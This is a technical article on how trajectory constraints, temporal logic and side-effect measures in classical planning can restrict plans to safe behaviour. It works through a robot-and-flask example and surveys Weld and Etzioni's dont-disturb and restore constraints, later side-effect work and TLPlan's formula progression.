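# Trajectory constraints in classical planning as a way to restrict plans to safe behaviours

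## Plans, state trajectories and what a safety constraint rules out

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that works out courses of action in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the current situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. In classical planning, the basic form of the problem, the description includes everything relevant about the world, and only the agent's actions change the world.

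The basic form is limited for safety purposes because only the final state counts, apart from the conditions for taking each action. If the task is to bring a chemical from one room to another, a route through a crowded office is as acceptable as any other, and a planner that searches for short plans will return it if it is the shortest. A trajectory constraint is a condition on the whole sequence of states that a plan passes through. Adding one shrinks the set of acceptable plans, in the hope of removing the dangerous ones. Whether it does depends on the wording of the constraint and, more problematically, on how well the planner's model matches the world.

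### The classical model

Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues (2021), in *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away*, define a classical planning problem as a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩. F is a set of facts, and a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, with all other facts false. A is the set of actions. Each action *a* has a precondition Pre(*a*), which is a logical formula over the facts, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. I is the initial state, and the goal G is also a formula over the facts.

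An action is applicable in a state *s* if *s* satisfies its precondition. Applying the action removes from *s* the facts it makes false, adds the facts it makes true, and leaves the rest unchanged. A plan is a finite sequence of actions *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ that generates states *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ, where *s*₀ is the initial state, each *a*ᵢ is applicable in *s*ᵢ, and *s*ₙ satisfies the goal. The sequence *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ is the state trajectory, which has one more state than the plan has actions.

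These definitions rely on strong assumptions. The planner has complete knowledge of the initial state, and each action has exactly one outcome in any given state. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, also state the classical assumption that the agent executing the plan is the only source of change. A trajectory constraint therefore restricts only the states the model predicts, so if a colleague takes the chemical away, the predicted trajectory still satisfies every constraint.

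### A flask, five rooms and two rules

A robot works in a building with five rooms, S, C, L, X and Y. Doors connect S with C, C with L, S with X, X with Y, and Y with L. People work in C. The robot and an unsealed flask start in S, and the goal is for the flask to stand in L. The robot can move to a neighbouring room, pick up the flask, drop it, or seal it. It can seal the flask only when it is beside the flask and not carrying it.

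Twelve facts describe this world: `at(r)` for the robot being in room r and `flask(r)` for the flask standing in room r, with five of each, plus `held` and `sealed`. There are 25 actions: ten moves (one per door and direction) and a pick, a drop and a seal for each room. Only 60 of the 4,096 combinations of facts are reachable from the initial state, because the robot is in one of five rooms, the flask is in one of five rooms or in the gripper, and the flask is either open or sealed. Each reachable state can therefore be written as a triple of the robot's room, the flask's place and the flask's condition.

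| Plan | Actions | State trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Short plan (4) | pick, move to C, move to L, drop | (S, S, open) → (S, held, open) → (C, held, open) → (L, held, open) → (L, L, open) |
| Detour (5) | pick, move to X, move to Y, move to L, drop | (S, S, open) → (S, held, open) → (X, held, open) → (Y, held, open) → (L, held, open) → (L, L, open) |
| Sealed detour (6) | seal, pick, move to X, move to Y, move to L, drop | (S, S, open) → (S, S, sealed) → (S, held, sealed) → (X, held, sealed) → (Y, held, sealed) → (L, held, sealed) → (L, L, sealed) |

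Without any constraint, the short plan is the best one. Suppose a room-C rule forbids the robot from being in C while carrying the flask. The short plan breaks this rule in its third state, and every other plan that takes the flask through C breaks it too, whether or not the flask is sealed. The flask only moves in the gripper, and the only other route from S to L goes through X and Y, so the detour is the shortest plan left. The rule still allows a plan in which the robot first goes into C and back with an empty gripper.

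A sealing rule, "do not carry the flask before sealing it", rules out both the short plan and the detour. Both violate it at the second state, where the robot has just lifted an open flask. On its own, this rule would still allow a five-action plan that seals the flask and then carries it straight through C. The shortest plan that satisfies both rules has six actions, sealing the flask and then taking the detour.

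Together, the two rules forbid only six of the 60 states and make the plan two actions longer. The room-C rule forbids two states. Since no action ever unseals the flask, the sealing rule amounts to forbidding the five states in which the robot holds the open flask. One state is forbidden by both rules.

### What goals and preconditions leave out

A planning problem already has a goal and preconditions where conditions can go, so a reader may reasonably ask why a safety constraint needs anything new.

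A goal cannot enforce the room-C rule. The short plan and the detour end in the same state, (L, L, open), so they satisfy the same goals. Adding `sealed` to the goal does not enforce the sealing rule either. The plan "pick, move to X, move to Y, move to L, drop, seal" also has six actions and ends in the same state as the sealed detour, but the flask is open the whole time it is being carried.

Preconditions work better. To enforce the room-C rule, a modeller can require an empty gripper for the two moves into C and forbid picking up the flask in C. To enforce the sealing rule, the modeller only needs to make `sealed` a precondition of all five pick actions. For a model this small, this may be the sensible choice. But the modeller has to find every action that could bring about a forbidden state, and has to remember the rule whenever somebody adds an action, such as a goods lift from X to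 C. Preconditions also don't distinguish what the robot can't do from what it mustn't do. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) allows for this distinction by recognising that some constraints are safety or operating conditions that every valid plan must respect, even though no physical limitation imposes them.

Preconditions can fail to enforce rules about the past. Suppose the laboratory adds a hygiene rule that after a visit to C, the robot must go through the air shower in X before it picks up the flask. If the robot goes from S to C and back, it returns to the initial state, (S, S, open). It should be allowed to pick up the flask before the trip but not straight after it. No precondition can enforce this, because a precondition is a formula over the twelve facts that make up the state, and those facts are the same both times.

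Preconditions can express conditions on history if the modeller adds a thirteenth fact, `exposed`. Every move into C makes it true, every move into X makes it false, and picking requires it to be false. The state then includes the relevant history, but the modeller has to invent such a fact for each rule and maintain it in every relevant action. With a trajectory constraint, the modeller writes the rule once and leaves that bookkeeping to a program. In PDDL3, the version of the standard planning language that introduced such constraints, Gerevini and Long distinguish a precondition, which refers to the single state in which the action applies, from a trajectory constraint, which refers to the entire sequence of states.

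### Temporal logic for plans

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the usual notation for these conditions. Computer scientists first proposed it for specifying concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. It extends ordinary logic with operators that refer to later positions in a sequence of states:

- `next f` means that f holds in the following state. At the start of the short plan `next held` is true; at the start of the sealed detour it is false, because the robot seals first.
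- `always f` means that f holds now and in every later state. The room-C rule is `always not (at(C) and held)`.
- `eventually f` means that f holds now or in some later state. `eventually at(X)` is true of both detours and false of the short plan.
- `f until g` means that g holds now or in some later state, and that f holds in every state before that one. `(not held) until sealed` is true of the sealed detour only.

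Until is the basic operator, since `eventually f` is the same as `true until f`, and `always f` is the same as `not eventually not f`. The expressive power comes from nesting these operators. With the room-C rule already in place, the hygiene rule becomes `always (at(C) implies (((not held) until at(X)) or always not held))`, which needs no extra fact. The final `always not held` covers the case where the robot visits C and never touches the flask again.

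Standard LTL describes infinite sequences of states, but a plan produces a finite one. Bacchus and Kabanza extend it by repeating the last state forever, on the grounds that nothing changes once the only agent has stopped acting. Bauer and Haslum describe this as the most common reading in planning. The alternative is LTLf, which is interpreted over finite sequences. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) give `always` and `eventually` their obvious meanings up to the last state, and make `next f` false in that state for every f, because there is no next state.

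Whether the last state is treated as repeating forever can change which plans a constraint allows. For example, the requirement that the flask stays in L once it is there can be written as `always (flask(L) implies next flask(L))`. If the last state repeats forever, the short plan satisfies this constraint. Under LTLf, the short plan violates it, as does every other plan that reaches the goal, because in the last state `flask(L)` is true and `next flask(L)` is false. The modeller has to write "if there is a next state, the flask is still in L", which in LTLf is `not next not flask(L)`. In standard LTL, the two versions are equivalent. *Planning with First-Order Temporally Extended Goals Using Heuristic Search* (Baier and McIlraith, 2006) uses a similar finite logic and adds a marker, `final`, for the last state, which makes it possible to express conditions that LTL can't, such as a fact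 holding two states before the plan ends.

Other formulas require much less on finite sequences than on infinite ones. Over an infinite run, `always eventually at(S)` requires the robot to keep returning to S. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite sequence a formula of this shape only constrains the last state. A plan can therefore satisfy it by visiting S only at the end, so the formula doesn't enforce a regular patrol.

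LTLf can also describe the planning problem itself. De Giacomo and Vardi encode the initial state, preconditions, effects and goal as formulas, and a plan exists exactly when some finite sequence satisfies all of them. A trajectory constraint is then one more formula in the conjunction, though searching efficiently with it is a separate problem.

### Safety and liveness

The technical sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one, though in some ways broader. It goes back to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), which divides the properties one has to prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, such as the program stopping with a wrong output. A liveness property states that something must happen, such as the program terminating.

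Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined safety and liveness precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They treated a property P as a set of infinite state sequences and extended a terminating run by repeating its final state, as planners later did. P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite prefix that no continuation can put in P. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has some continuation that puts it in P.

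The room-C rule is a safety property. Once the robot has picked up the flask and moved into C, the third state violates the rule, and nothing the robot does afterwards can undo that. "The flask eventually stands in L" is a liveness property, because any partial plan can be continued to a state where the flask stands in L. The definition allows any continuation at all, including ones that no available action would produce. If the robot were able to smash the flask, the property would still count as liveness, even though a plan that smashed the flask too early could no longer satisfy it. Bacchus and Kabanza mention a less dramatic case, a partial plan that uses up a resource it will need later and cannot replace.

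For a planner, safety and liveness properties differ mainly in when a violation can be detected. As soon as a partial plan violates a safety property, the planner can discard it and every plan that begins the same way. A liveness property gives no such grounds for discarding a partial plan. Baier and McIlraith therefore criticised planners that only prune. These planners do well on conditions like keeping a door open, but less well on conditions the agent has to bring about, because pruning doesn't steer the search towards anything. Bonassi and colleagues similarly divide trajectory constraints into those whose violation always justifies discarding the partial plan and those that set intermediate goals. On a finite plan, even an "eventually" constraint can be judged true or false at the last state, which is why De Giacomo and Vardi consider the word "liveness" not fully appropriate there.

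Many useful conditions combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and "until" is their example. `(not held) until sealed` forbids carrying an open flask, but it also requires the robot to seal the flask at some point. The sealing rule in English contains only the prohibition. This makes no difference in the flask problem, since the robot has to carry the flask to reach the goal. But if the flask started in L, doing nothing would satisfy the English rule and violate the formula. A faithful version adds `or always not held`. Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. Bacchus and Kabanza note that even deciding whether an LTL formula is a safety formula is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method is known.

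The distinction between safety and liveness properties doesn't have much to do with harm. Alpern and Schneider list first-come-first-served as a safety property. A requirement that the robot eventually raise the alarm after a spill would be a liveness property, although most people would call it a safety measure.

### One formula, three uses

The same formula can be given to a planner for different reasons. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* mentions two, which are to describe the properties a user wants solutions to have and to give the planner advice about the domain. The formula doesn't show which reason was intended, but what counts as a mistake depends on that reason.

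Control knowledge is advice that helps a planner avoid unnecessary search. Even classical planning can take a lot of computation, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of facts, and a formula that identifies pointless partial plans can avoid most of that work. For the flask, good advice is never to put it down outside L. Any plan that does so contains a drop and a later pick in the same room, and removing those two actions and everything between them leaves a shorter plan that still reaches the goal. Bacchus and Kabanza state that such advice should eliminate only redundant plans. Their planner is then sure to find a plan whenever one exists, provided that the underlying search is exhaustive and at least one plan always satisfies the formula.

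By that standard the room-C rule is bad advice, because it excludes the short plan, which is the best solution to the problem as stated. As a hard constraint, a condition that every valid plan must satisfy, the rule should exclude that plan, which reaches the goal but is unacceptable. If somebody locks the door between X and Y, no plan satisfies the rule. The planner has then failed to find a plan that exists if the rule was meant as control knowledge, but "no plan" is the right answer if it was meant as a hard constraint, and the flask stays in S.

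A preference instead adds a penalty to any plan that violates it. Gerevini and Long give each preference a numerical weight and add the weights of the violated ones to whatever else the user wants to minimise, so a user can say, for example, that spreading the work over every aircraft is worth 100 units of fuel. Suppose the planner minimises the number of actions plus a weight *w* for breaking the room-C rule. The short plan scores 4 + *w* and the detour scores 5, so the robot keeps the flask out of C only if *w* is greater than 1 (at exactly 1 the two plans tie). In their scheme a plan either satisfies a preference or violates it, so a plan that carries the flask through C five times gets the same penalty *w* as a plan that does it once.

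That is a reasonable way to handle fuel, or a preference for having all the trucks back at the depot by evening. But it makes the protection of the people in C depend on the cost of the alternative plans. When the door between X and Y is locked, the flask can reach L only through C, so a planner that has to deliver it will take it that way for any finite *w*.

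## Weld and Etzioni's planner that refuses to do harm (1994)

The room-C rule has to outrank the order to deliver the flask if it is to protect the people in C regardless of the alternatives. Weld and Etzioni proposed a planner with that ranking in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)* (1994). The title refers to science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction, and takes priority over obeying orders.

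Their main example is a softbot, or software robot, which carries out commands on a computer. A user tells it to bring disk use below 90%, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of documents) without first copying them to tape. Those files don't appear in the goal, so a classical planner accepts a plan that deletes them.

One remedy is a utility function, which ranks the possible states of the world from better to worse. Weld and Etzioni decided against it because it turns planning into optimisation. The planner then has to look for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which in the worst case means examining every plan. They also considered writing the constraints in a general temporal logic and having the agent prove that each action is harmless before taking it. They called this elegant but computationally intractable. Their objection concerns the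 work of proof. Evaluating a formula on the states of one plan takes much less work, and Bacchus and Kabanza later built a planner that does this. Weld and Etzioni also did not want to rely on an agent that only reacts to its surroundings, since somebody would have to re-engineer it for each new goal and for each user with a different idea of harm.

Weld and Etzioni chose two narrow kinds of constraint, `dont-disturb` and `restore`, which an ordinary planner of the time could check while building a plan.

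### Constraints on what the agent may disturb

A `dont-disturb` constraint takes a logical formula C, which may contain variables. The softbot's constraint is `dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file))`. Since f stands for any object, the constraint applies to each file separately. A file that is on disk or tape must remain on at least one of them.

For the formal definition, let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action. Let θ be a substitution, which replaces the variables in C with particular objects, and write W ⊨ Cθ if the resulting instance of C is true in W. A plan with n actions satisfies `dont-disturb(C)` if, for every θ and every j from 1 to n,

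if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

In words, every instance of C that is true at the start has to be true after each action.

`dont-disturb C` differs from `always C` when some instance of C is false in the initial state. Suppose that paper.tex and notes.tex are on the disk, but thesis.tex has already been deleted. Applying `always` to all three files rules out every plan, because the instance for thesis.tex is false from the start. `dont-disturb` imposes an `always` constraint only on paper.tex and notes.tex. Any `dont-disturb` constraint can be translated into temporal logic this way, by putting `always` in front of each instance that is initially true. It is therefore a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

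Weld and Etzioni give the example of a user called Gore, whose files the agent must keep protected from reading. If Gore's .plan file is already readable when the agent starts, the agent doesn't have to protect it. They describe this as a ban on creating additional violations, but the definition is slightly weaker because it doesn't protect an instance that starts out false. The agent could therefore protect the .plan file and later make it readable again. Similarly, if the robot starts in C with the flask in its gripper, no plan satisfies `always not (at(C) and held)`, whereas `dont-disturb(not (at(C) and held))` forbids nothing, so the robot may carry the flask in and out of C repeatedly.

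`dont-disturb` constraints tolerate existing violations, so they can't contradict each other. An agent that does nothing satisfies all of them, though it may not be able to satisfy them and also reach its goal. Weld and Etzioni point out that consistency is undecidable for ordinary constraints on behaviour, meaning that no algorithm can check it in every case. Their example of a consistent `dont-disturb` constraint is `dont-disturb(P(x) and not P(x))`, which they take to mean that the agent may not change the truth value of any instance of P. By their own definition, however, this constraint forbids nothing, because no instance of a contradiction is true at the start. Expressing the intended meaning takes two constraints, `dont-disturb(P(x))` and `dont-disturb(not P(x))`.

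### The violation test and the four repairs

Weld and Etzioni assume a planner that works backwards from the goal. It picks a condition that the plan doesn't yet achieve, adds an action that achieves it, and treats the action's preconditions as subgoals. Such planners already check whether a new action might undo a condition that another part of the plan relies on. Weld and Etzioni extended that check to cover harm.

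Before adding an action, the planner computes `violation(E, C)` for each of the action's effects E and each constraint C. This is the condition under which E makes C false. If the effect makes P false and the constraint is `P or Q`, the result is `not Q`, because the effect violates the constraint only when Q is false too. A result of "false" means the effect can't violate the constraint. For any other result, the planner has to use one of four repairs.

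Suppose the softbot considers `rm paper.tex`, which deletes the file. The command's effect is `not isa(paper.tex, file)`, and the test returns `not written.to.tape(paper.tex)`.

| Repair | When it applies | What the planner does | For `rm paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect is already true in the initial state | Adds the action as it is | Unavailable, because the file exists at the start |
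| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition | Adds the action, and a subgoal that makes this condition false when the action starts | Unavailable, because `rm` has its effect unconditionally |
| Evade | Some way exists to keep the violation condition false after the action | Adds the action, and a subgoal that ensures this | Copy the file to tape first |
| Refuse | Always | Leaves the action out and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal | Free the space some other way |

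To evade, the planner uses regression to work out what must hold before the action for the file to be on tape after it. Regression is a general method that later work also uses to compile constraints away. Since `rm` doesn't affect the tape, the file must already be on tape, so the planner adds an archiving action.

In the flask example, the sealing rule becomes `dont-disturb(sealed or not held)`. When the planner considers picking up the flask, the test returns `not sealed`. Evasion then uses regression to produce `sealed` as a subgoal, so the modeller doesn't have to add that precondition to the pick actions by hand. The hygiene rule still needs the extra fact `exposed`, because C can only describe a single state.

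If the planner rejects every way of reaching the goal, the agent has no plan and declines the order. Weld and Etzioni want a softbot to do this when it can free disk space only by deleting valuable files.

The disavow repair is too permissive as Weld and Etzioni word it. Suppose the tape is blank at the start and the user wants it blank at the end. The softbot copies paper.tex to tape, deletes it from the disk and then erases the tape. Erasing makes `written.to.tape(paper.tex)` false, but it was also false in the initial state, so the planner may disavow this effect. The file is now lost, and the plan violates the definition because the file's instance of the constraint was true at the start. The planner should instead check whether that instance was false at the start. They use this test in their algorithm for `restore`, so the mistake may just be a slip in the wording.

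One call to `violation` takes time at most proportional to *e* times *c*, or O(*ec*), where *e* is the number of literals (facts or negated facts) in the action's effects and *c* is the number of literals in the constraint when it is written as a conjunction of disjunctions. For `rm paper.tex` and the backup constraint, *e* is 1 and *c* is 2. Finding a safe plan can take far longer than detecting a possible violation. Refusing actions may speed up the search by leaving fewer options to try, but Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that it may also force the planner to search much deeper, or even to run forever. The test can also be overcautious when an effect contains a variable that the planner hasn't yet tied to an object, so the planner may miss a safe plan.

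### Cleaning up afterwards

Some conditions only need to hold once the agent has finished. A softbot that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files, which is fine as long as it compresses them again. Weld and Etzioni express this as `restore(compressed(f))`. A plan with n actions satisfies `restore(C)` for a goal G if, for every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

Only the final state Wₙ counts, and an instance is exempt if the goal itself requires it to be false.

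A `dont-disturb` constraint takes priority over the goal, and the goal takes priority over a `restore` constraint. So `dont-disturb` is a hard constraint, while `restore` is closer to a preference, and a modeller could later write it as one in PDDL3.

The definition of `restore` captures only part of this ranking. For example, `restore(flask(r))` is satisfied only if the robot leaves the flask where it was, so no plan that delivers the flask to L can satisfy it. Yet the goal `flask(L)` doesn't logically imply `not flask(S)`, because Weld and Etzioni ban general laws from their models, including the law that a flask can only be in one place. Every successful plan is therefore untidy by the definition, and only the planning algorithm gives priority to the goal.

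That algorithm first finds a safe plan for the goal without considering tidiness. It then goes through the plan's actions and uses the violation test to find effects that break a `restore` constraint. If that instance of the constrained condition was true at the start, the planner adds a cleanup goal to make it true again and tries to extend the plan to achieve it. If it runs out of ways to achieve a cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and moves on to the next. It also tests the cleanup actions themselves, because wiping the kitchen counter may put crumbs on a clean floor.

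The algorithm can miss a tidy plan. Suppose two actions would each achieve the goal safely, but one leaves a permanent mess and the other leaves none. If the planner picks the messy action in the first phase, the second phase can't clean up after it. Letting the planner revise its choice would solve the problem, but it might then have to try every possible way of achieving the goal.

Weld and Etzioni say that this problem didn't arise in the cases they investigated, partly because most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible. They also conjecture that a planner can usually achieve cleanup goals one after another, in any order, without undoing the earlier ones. If both claims hold, the extra work grows only linearly with the number of cleanup goals.

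### Evidence and admitted limits

Weld and Etzioni support their proposal with complexity analysis and worked examples. They ran no benchmark tests and give no running times or counts of harm avoided. They present the paper mainly as an appeal to other researchers, and don't claim to have found the right way to formalise harm.

Much later, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tested a closely related kind of constraint on a large scale in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*. They studied formulas that must be false throughout a plan. A set of `dont-disturb` constraints takes this form once its instances are known, because the planner must avoid any state in which one of them is false. One of their techniques learns during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, so the planner can turn back before reaching it. In their experiment, these techniques often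 did better than compiling the condition away or only discarding states in which it was already true.

Safety constraints were also an early feature of the standard planning language. Weld wrote its manual, *PDDL*, with Ghallab, Howe and colleagues for the 1998 planning competition.

Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that their two constraints don't cover harm through inaction, which Asimov's law also forbids. An agent that lets somebody delete their own files violates neither constraint. Weld and Etzioni consider adding an argument that names whose behaviour the constraint covers, so that the agent could, for example, clean up after a user called Sam and try to prevent his safety violations. But the agent doesn't know Sam's goals, so it might undo something he wanted or tidy up while he is still working. They expect that users would find such an agent extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete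 information might also spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent instead of doing useful work.

Resources are another problem, because a plan may have good reason to use some up. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but no more than necessary. Weld and Etzioni suggest a `min-consume` constraint that requires the agent to use as little as possible. However, finding the plan that uses the least may mean examining every plan, which they wanted to avoid when they rejected utility functions.

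Weld and Etzioni put the most emphasis on their assumptions of a static world and complete information, and they leave open how to relax them. Even under those assumptions, the agent protects only what the constraint mentions. A softbot that overwrites paper.tex with an empty file satisfies the backup constraint, because a file called paper.tex still exists.

### Side effects and what other agents can still do

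Someone has to write the `dont-disturb` and `restore` constraints and may forget one. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) looked for a default that doesn't require listing these constraints by hand. They write that classical planning has apparently overlooked the problem of incomplete objectives, although the 1994 softbot is a clear example of it.

Their simplest proposal is for the planner to reach the goal with as few fluent side effects as possible. A fluent side effect is a fact that differs between the start and end of the plan, unless the goal required the change. This is like having a `restore` constraint for every fact and its negation, and minimising the number that the plan violates.

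Counting changes is a poor measure of harm. In the flask problem, the short plan has three fluent side effects (the robot is no longer in S, it is now in L, and the flask is no longer in S). The sealed detour has the same three plus a fourth (the flask is now sealed). Sealing the flask for safety therefore counts as a side effect, while carrying it open past the people in C doesn't, because that doesn't change the final state.

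Klassen and colleagues therefore also define side effects by what other agents can still achieve. A plan has a goal side effect on an agent if the agent could reach some goal before the plan but not afterwards. The planner receives a list of possible goals for the other agents, each with a weight, and minimises the total weight of the goals it makes unreachable. The weights can represent how likely each goal is or how important it is to keep that goal reachable.

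In their example, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaves oil on every cell it touches. Animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals, for a score of 3. The truck can clean up to three cells, and cleaning the right ones lowers the score to 1. The raccoon can still reach the fountain, but not by the route it had planned. Klassen and colleagues' stricter measure, the policy side effect, counts the existing plans of other agents that no longer work, and it gives the cleaning plan a score of 2.

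They computed such plans by translating each task into an ordinary planning problem with action costs, and tested them on twelve small problems. The plans that minimised goal side effects blocked one goal in the truck problem and none in the other eleven. This is less impressive than it sounds, because standard planning, which ignored side effects, also blocked no goals in seven of the problems, and three of the remaining five are the same problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. In a floor-painting problem, minimising fluent side effects reduced them from six to two but blocked a goal that the standard plan had left reachable, which supports their case against merely counting changes. All the methods took at least ten times as long as standard planning.

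In Weld and Etzioni's ranking, all of these side effects would be on the level of `restore`. The planner minimises them only among plans that reach the goal, so if every route to the factory blocks the beaver, the truck still goes. The measures also depend only on the final state, so they can't replace a trajectory constraint. Klassen and colleagues point out that their method considers only what other agents can do immediately after the plan, and assumes that no other agent acts during it. They also note that a robot that preserves the listed goals may disrupt unlisted ones.

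Later work addressed some of these limits. A household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards may leave every object usable but still cause trouble because people no longer know where things are. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, studied such effects on knowledge and belief in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith (2023), in *Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, added preferences about beliefs to planning, such as "the other agents have true beliefs about this fact". In nine small problems, their planner satisfied many of these preferences, though it didn't always find the best plan. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with agents that act at the same time and cause harm only jointly, and divides the penalty for a joint side effect among them.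 It uses Markov decision processes, in which actions can have uncertain outcomes, instead of classical planning.

In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026) returned to counting changed facts, but weighed the changes against the cost of the plan. Their exact method checks every fact after the planner has reached the goal. An approximation that takes less computation raises the cost of each action according to how many initial facts it changes, so it also penalises changes that a later action reverses. Of 1,847 standard planning tasks, the planner solved 948 in their original form. With action cost and changes weighted equally, it solved 893 using the approximation but only 123 using the exact method. In 43 of those 123 tasks, the exact method found a less disruptive plan than ordinary planning did. With a very high weight on disruption, it reduced the number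 of changed facts in one satellite task from eight to three, and the cost of the plan rose from 9 to 12.

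## TLPlan: pruning a forward search with temporal formulas

TLPlan, Bacchus and Kabanza's planner, uses temporal logic without the proofs that deterred Weld and Etzioni. It builds plans forwards from the initial state, so it has a complete description of each state it reaches. Bacchus and Kabanza wanted to make planning faster, and the formulas in their experiments are control knowledge. But TLPlan accepts any formula of linear temporal logic, including the room-C rule, so a modeller might reasonably try to use it for safety. The published algorithm comes close to enforcing such a rule, but it leaves a gap at the plan's last state.

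### A formula on every state

A forward-chaining planner applies every applicable action to the initial state, then does the same with the resulting states, and stops when it reaches a state that satisfies the goal. In the late 1990s most planning researchers preferred other methods, such as searching over partially ordered plans, because a blind forward search has too many possible action sequences to explore. For trajectory constraints, forward search has the advantage that every partial plan comes with a complete sequence of states.

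TLPlan labels each of these states with a formula, which is the condition that the rest of the trajectory has to satisfy, counting from that state. The initial state gets the user's formula. When the planner expands a state *w* with label *f*, it computes what remains to be satisfied from the next state onwards, and gives that new formula to all the successors of *w*. This step is called progression, and it follows one rule for each kind of formula:

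| Formula *f* | Progress(*f*, *w*) |
|---|---|
| no temporal operator in *f* | TRUE if *w* satisfies *f*, otherwise FALSE |
| `f1 and f2` | Progress(`f1`, *w*) and Progress(`f2`, *w*) |
| `not f1` | not Progress(`f1`, *w*) |
| `next f1` | `f1` |
| `f1 until f2` | Progress(`f2`, *w*) or (Progress(`f1`, *w*) and *f*) |
| `eventually f1` | Progress(`f1`, *w*) or *f* |
| `always f1` | Progress(`f1`, *w*) and *f* |
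| `for all x with g(x): f1` | Progress(`f1`, *w*) for each object that satisfies `g` in *w*, joined by "and" |
| `for some x with g(x): f1` | the same, joined by "or" |

The rule for `always` tests the current state and passes the whole formula on, so the next state gets the same test. The quantifiers are "bounded", meaning the variable ranges only over objects that satisfy a simple condition `g`, such as being a clear block. Progression replaces the quantifier with one copy of the formula for each of these objects, so there must be finitely many objects.

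After each step the planner simplifies the result. For example, "TRUE and *f*" becomes *f*, and "FALSE and *f*" becomes FALSE. If the whole label becomes FALSE, the planner abandons the branch.

Bacchus and Kabanza prove that a trajectory starting at *w*ᵢ satisfies *f* exactly when its remainder, starting at *w*ᵢ₊₁, satisfies the rewritten formula Progress(*f*, *w*ᵢ).

For the room-C rule, `always not (at(C) and held)`, the short plan from the flask example goes as follows:

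| State | `not (at(C) and held)` | Label for the successors |
|---|---|---|
| (S, S, open) | TRUE | TRUE and the rule, which simplifies to the rule |
| (S, held, open) | TRUE | the rule |
| (C, held, open) | FALSE | FALSE and the rule, which simplifies to FALSE |

The planner prunes the branch once the robot carries the flask into C, so it never considers the move to L, the drop, or anything else the robot could do from there. On the detour, every state passes the test and the label stays the same.

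Labels can also change as the plan progresses. The sealing rule `(not held) until sealed` stays the same while the flask stands open in S. If the robot seals the flask, the label becomes TRUE at the next progression and no longer constrains the plan. If the robot lifts the open flask, both halves of the "until" rule are false, so the label becomes FALSE.

Under the hygiene rule, a robot that has visited C must pass through the air shower in X before it picks up the flask. When the robot has gone from S to C and back with an empty gripper, it is again in the state (S, S, open), but the label now contains an extra condition, `((not held) until at(X)) or always not held`, which progression added when the robot was in C. If the robot picks up the flask now, that condition becomes FALSE. The label replaces the extra fact `exposed`, which the modeller would otherwise have to maintain. A planner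 that skips states it has already visited must compare labels too, because the same state can allow different continuations under different labels.

Progression is fast, and each step takes time proportional to the length of the formula if there are no quantifiers. With *k* nested quantifiers over *N* objects, the length of the result can grow to the order of *N*ᵏ, though Bacchus and Kabanza rarely needed more than three levels. Nested "until" formulas also grow as they progress, but mostly by repeating parts, and TLPlan stores and progresses each repeated part only once.

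### A control formula for the blocks world

The blocks world is a standard test for planners. A robot hand that holds one block at a time has to rearrange towers of blocks on a table. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block or unstack it.

Good advice in this domain depends on the goal, so Bacchus and Kabanza add an operator `GOAL(f)`, which is true when *f* holds in every state that satisfies the goal. When a formula uses this operator, TLPlan requires the goal to be a plain list of facts so that it can test *f* quickly by looking it up in the list.

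They start from the observation that towers can grow from the bottom up. A block *x* is the top of a good tower if nothing stands on it, the goal doesn't require the hand to hold it, and nothing from *x* down to the table conflicts with the goal. A conflict would be, for instance, a block on the table that the goal places on another block, or two blocks stacked together that the goal pairs with different neighbours. Nobody ever needs to take a good tower apart. The control formula begins with that:

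`always, for all clear x: goodtower(x) implies next (clear(x) or for some y on x: goodtower(y))`

The top of a good tower must therefore stay clear or receive a block that makes a taller good tower. If B stands on C as the goal requires, and the goal also puts A on B, the formula rules out both unstacking B and stacking anything other than A on it. The formula also protects towers that the goal doesn't mention, since they can't conflict with the goal.

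A clear block that isn't the top of a good tower is the top of a bad one. The hand will have to dismantle that tower sooner or later, so adding to it is a waste of time. Bacchus and Kabanza add a second condition inside the same `always`:

`badtower(x) implies next (no block is on x)`

This still permits one kind of pointless action. Suppose D lies alone on the table and belongs on A, but A isn't yet in its place on B. D counts as a bad tower, because it shouldn't be on the table, so the formula so far lets the hand pick it up. There is nowhere useful to put it, however. The last addition prevents this:

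`(ontable(x) and for some y with GOAL(on(x, y)): not goodtower(y)) implies next not holding(x)`

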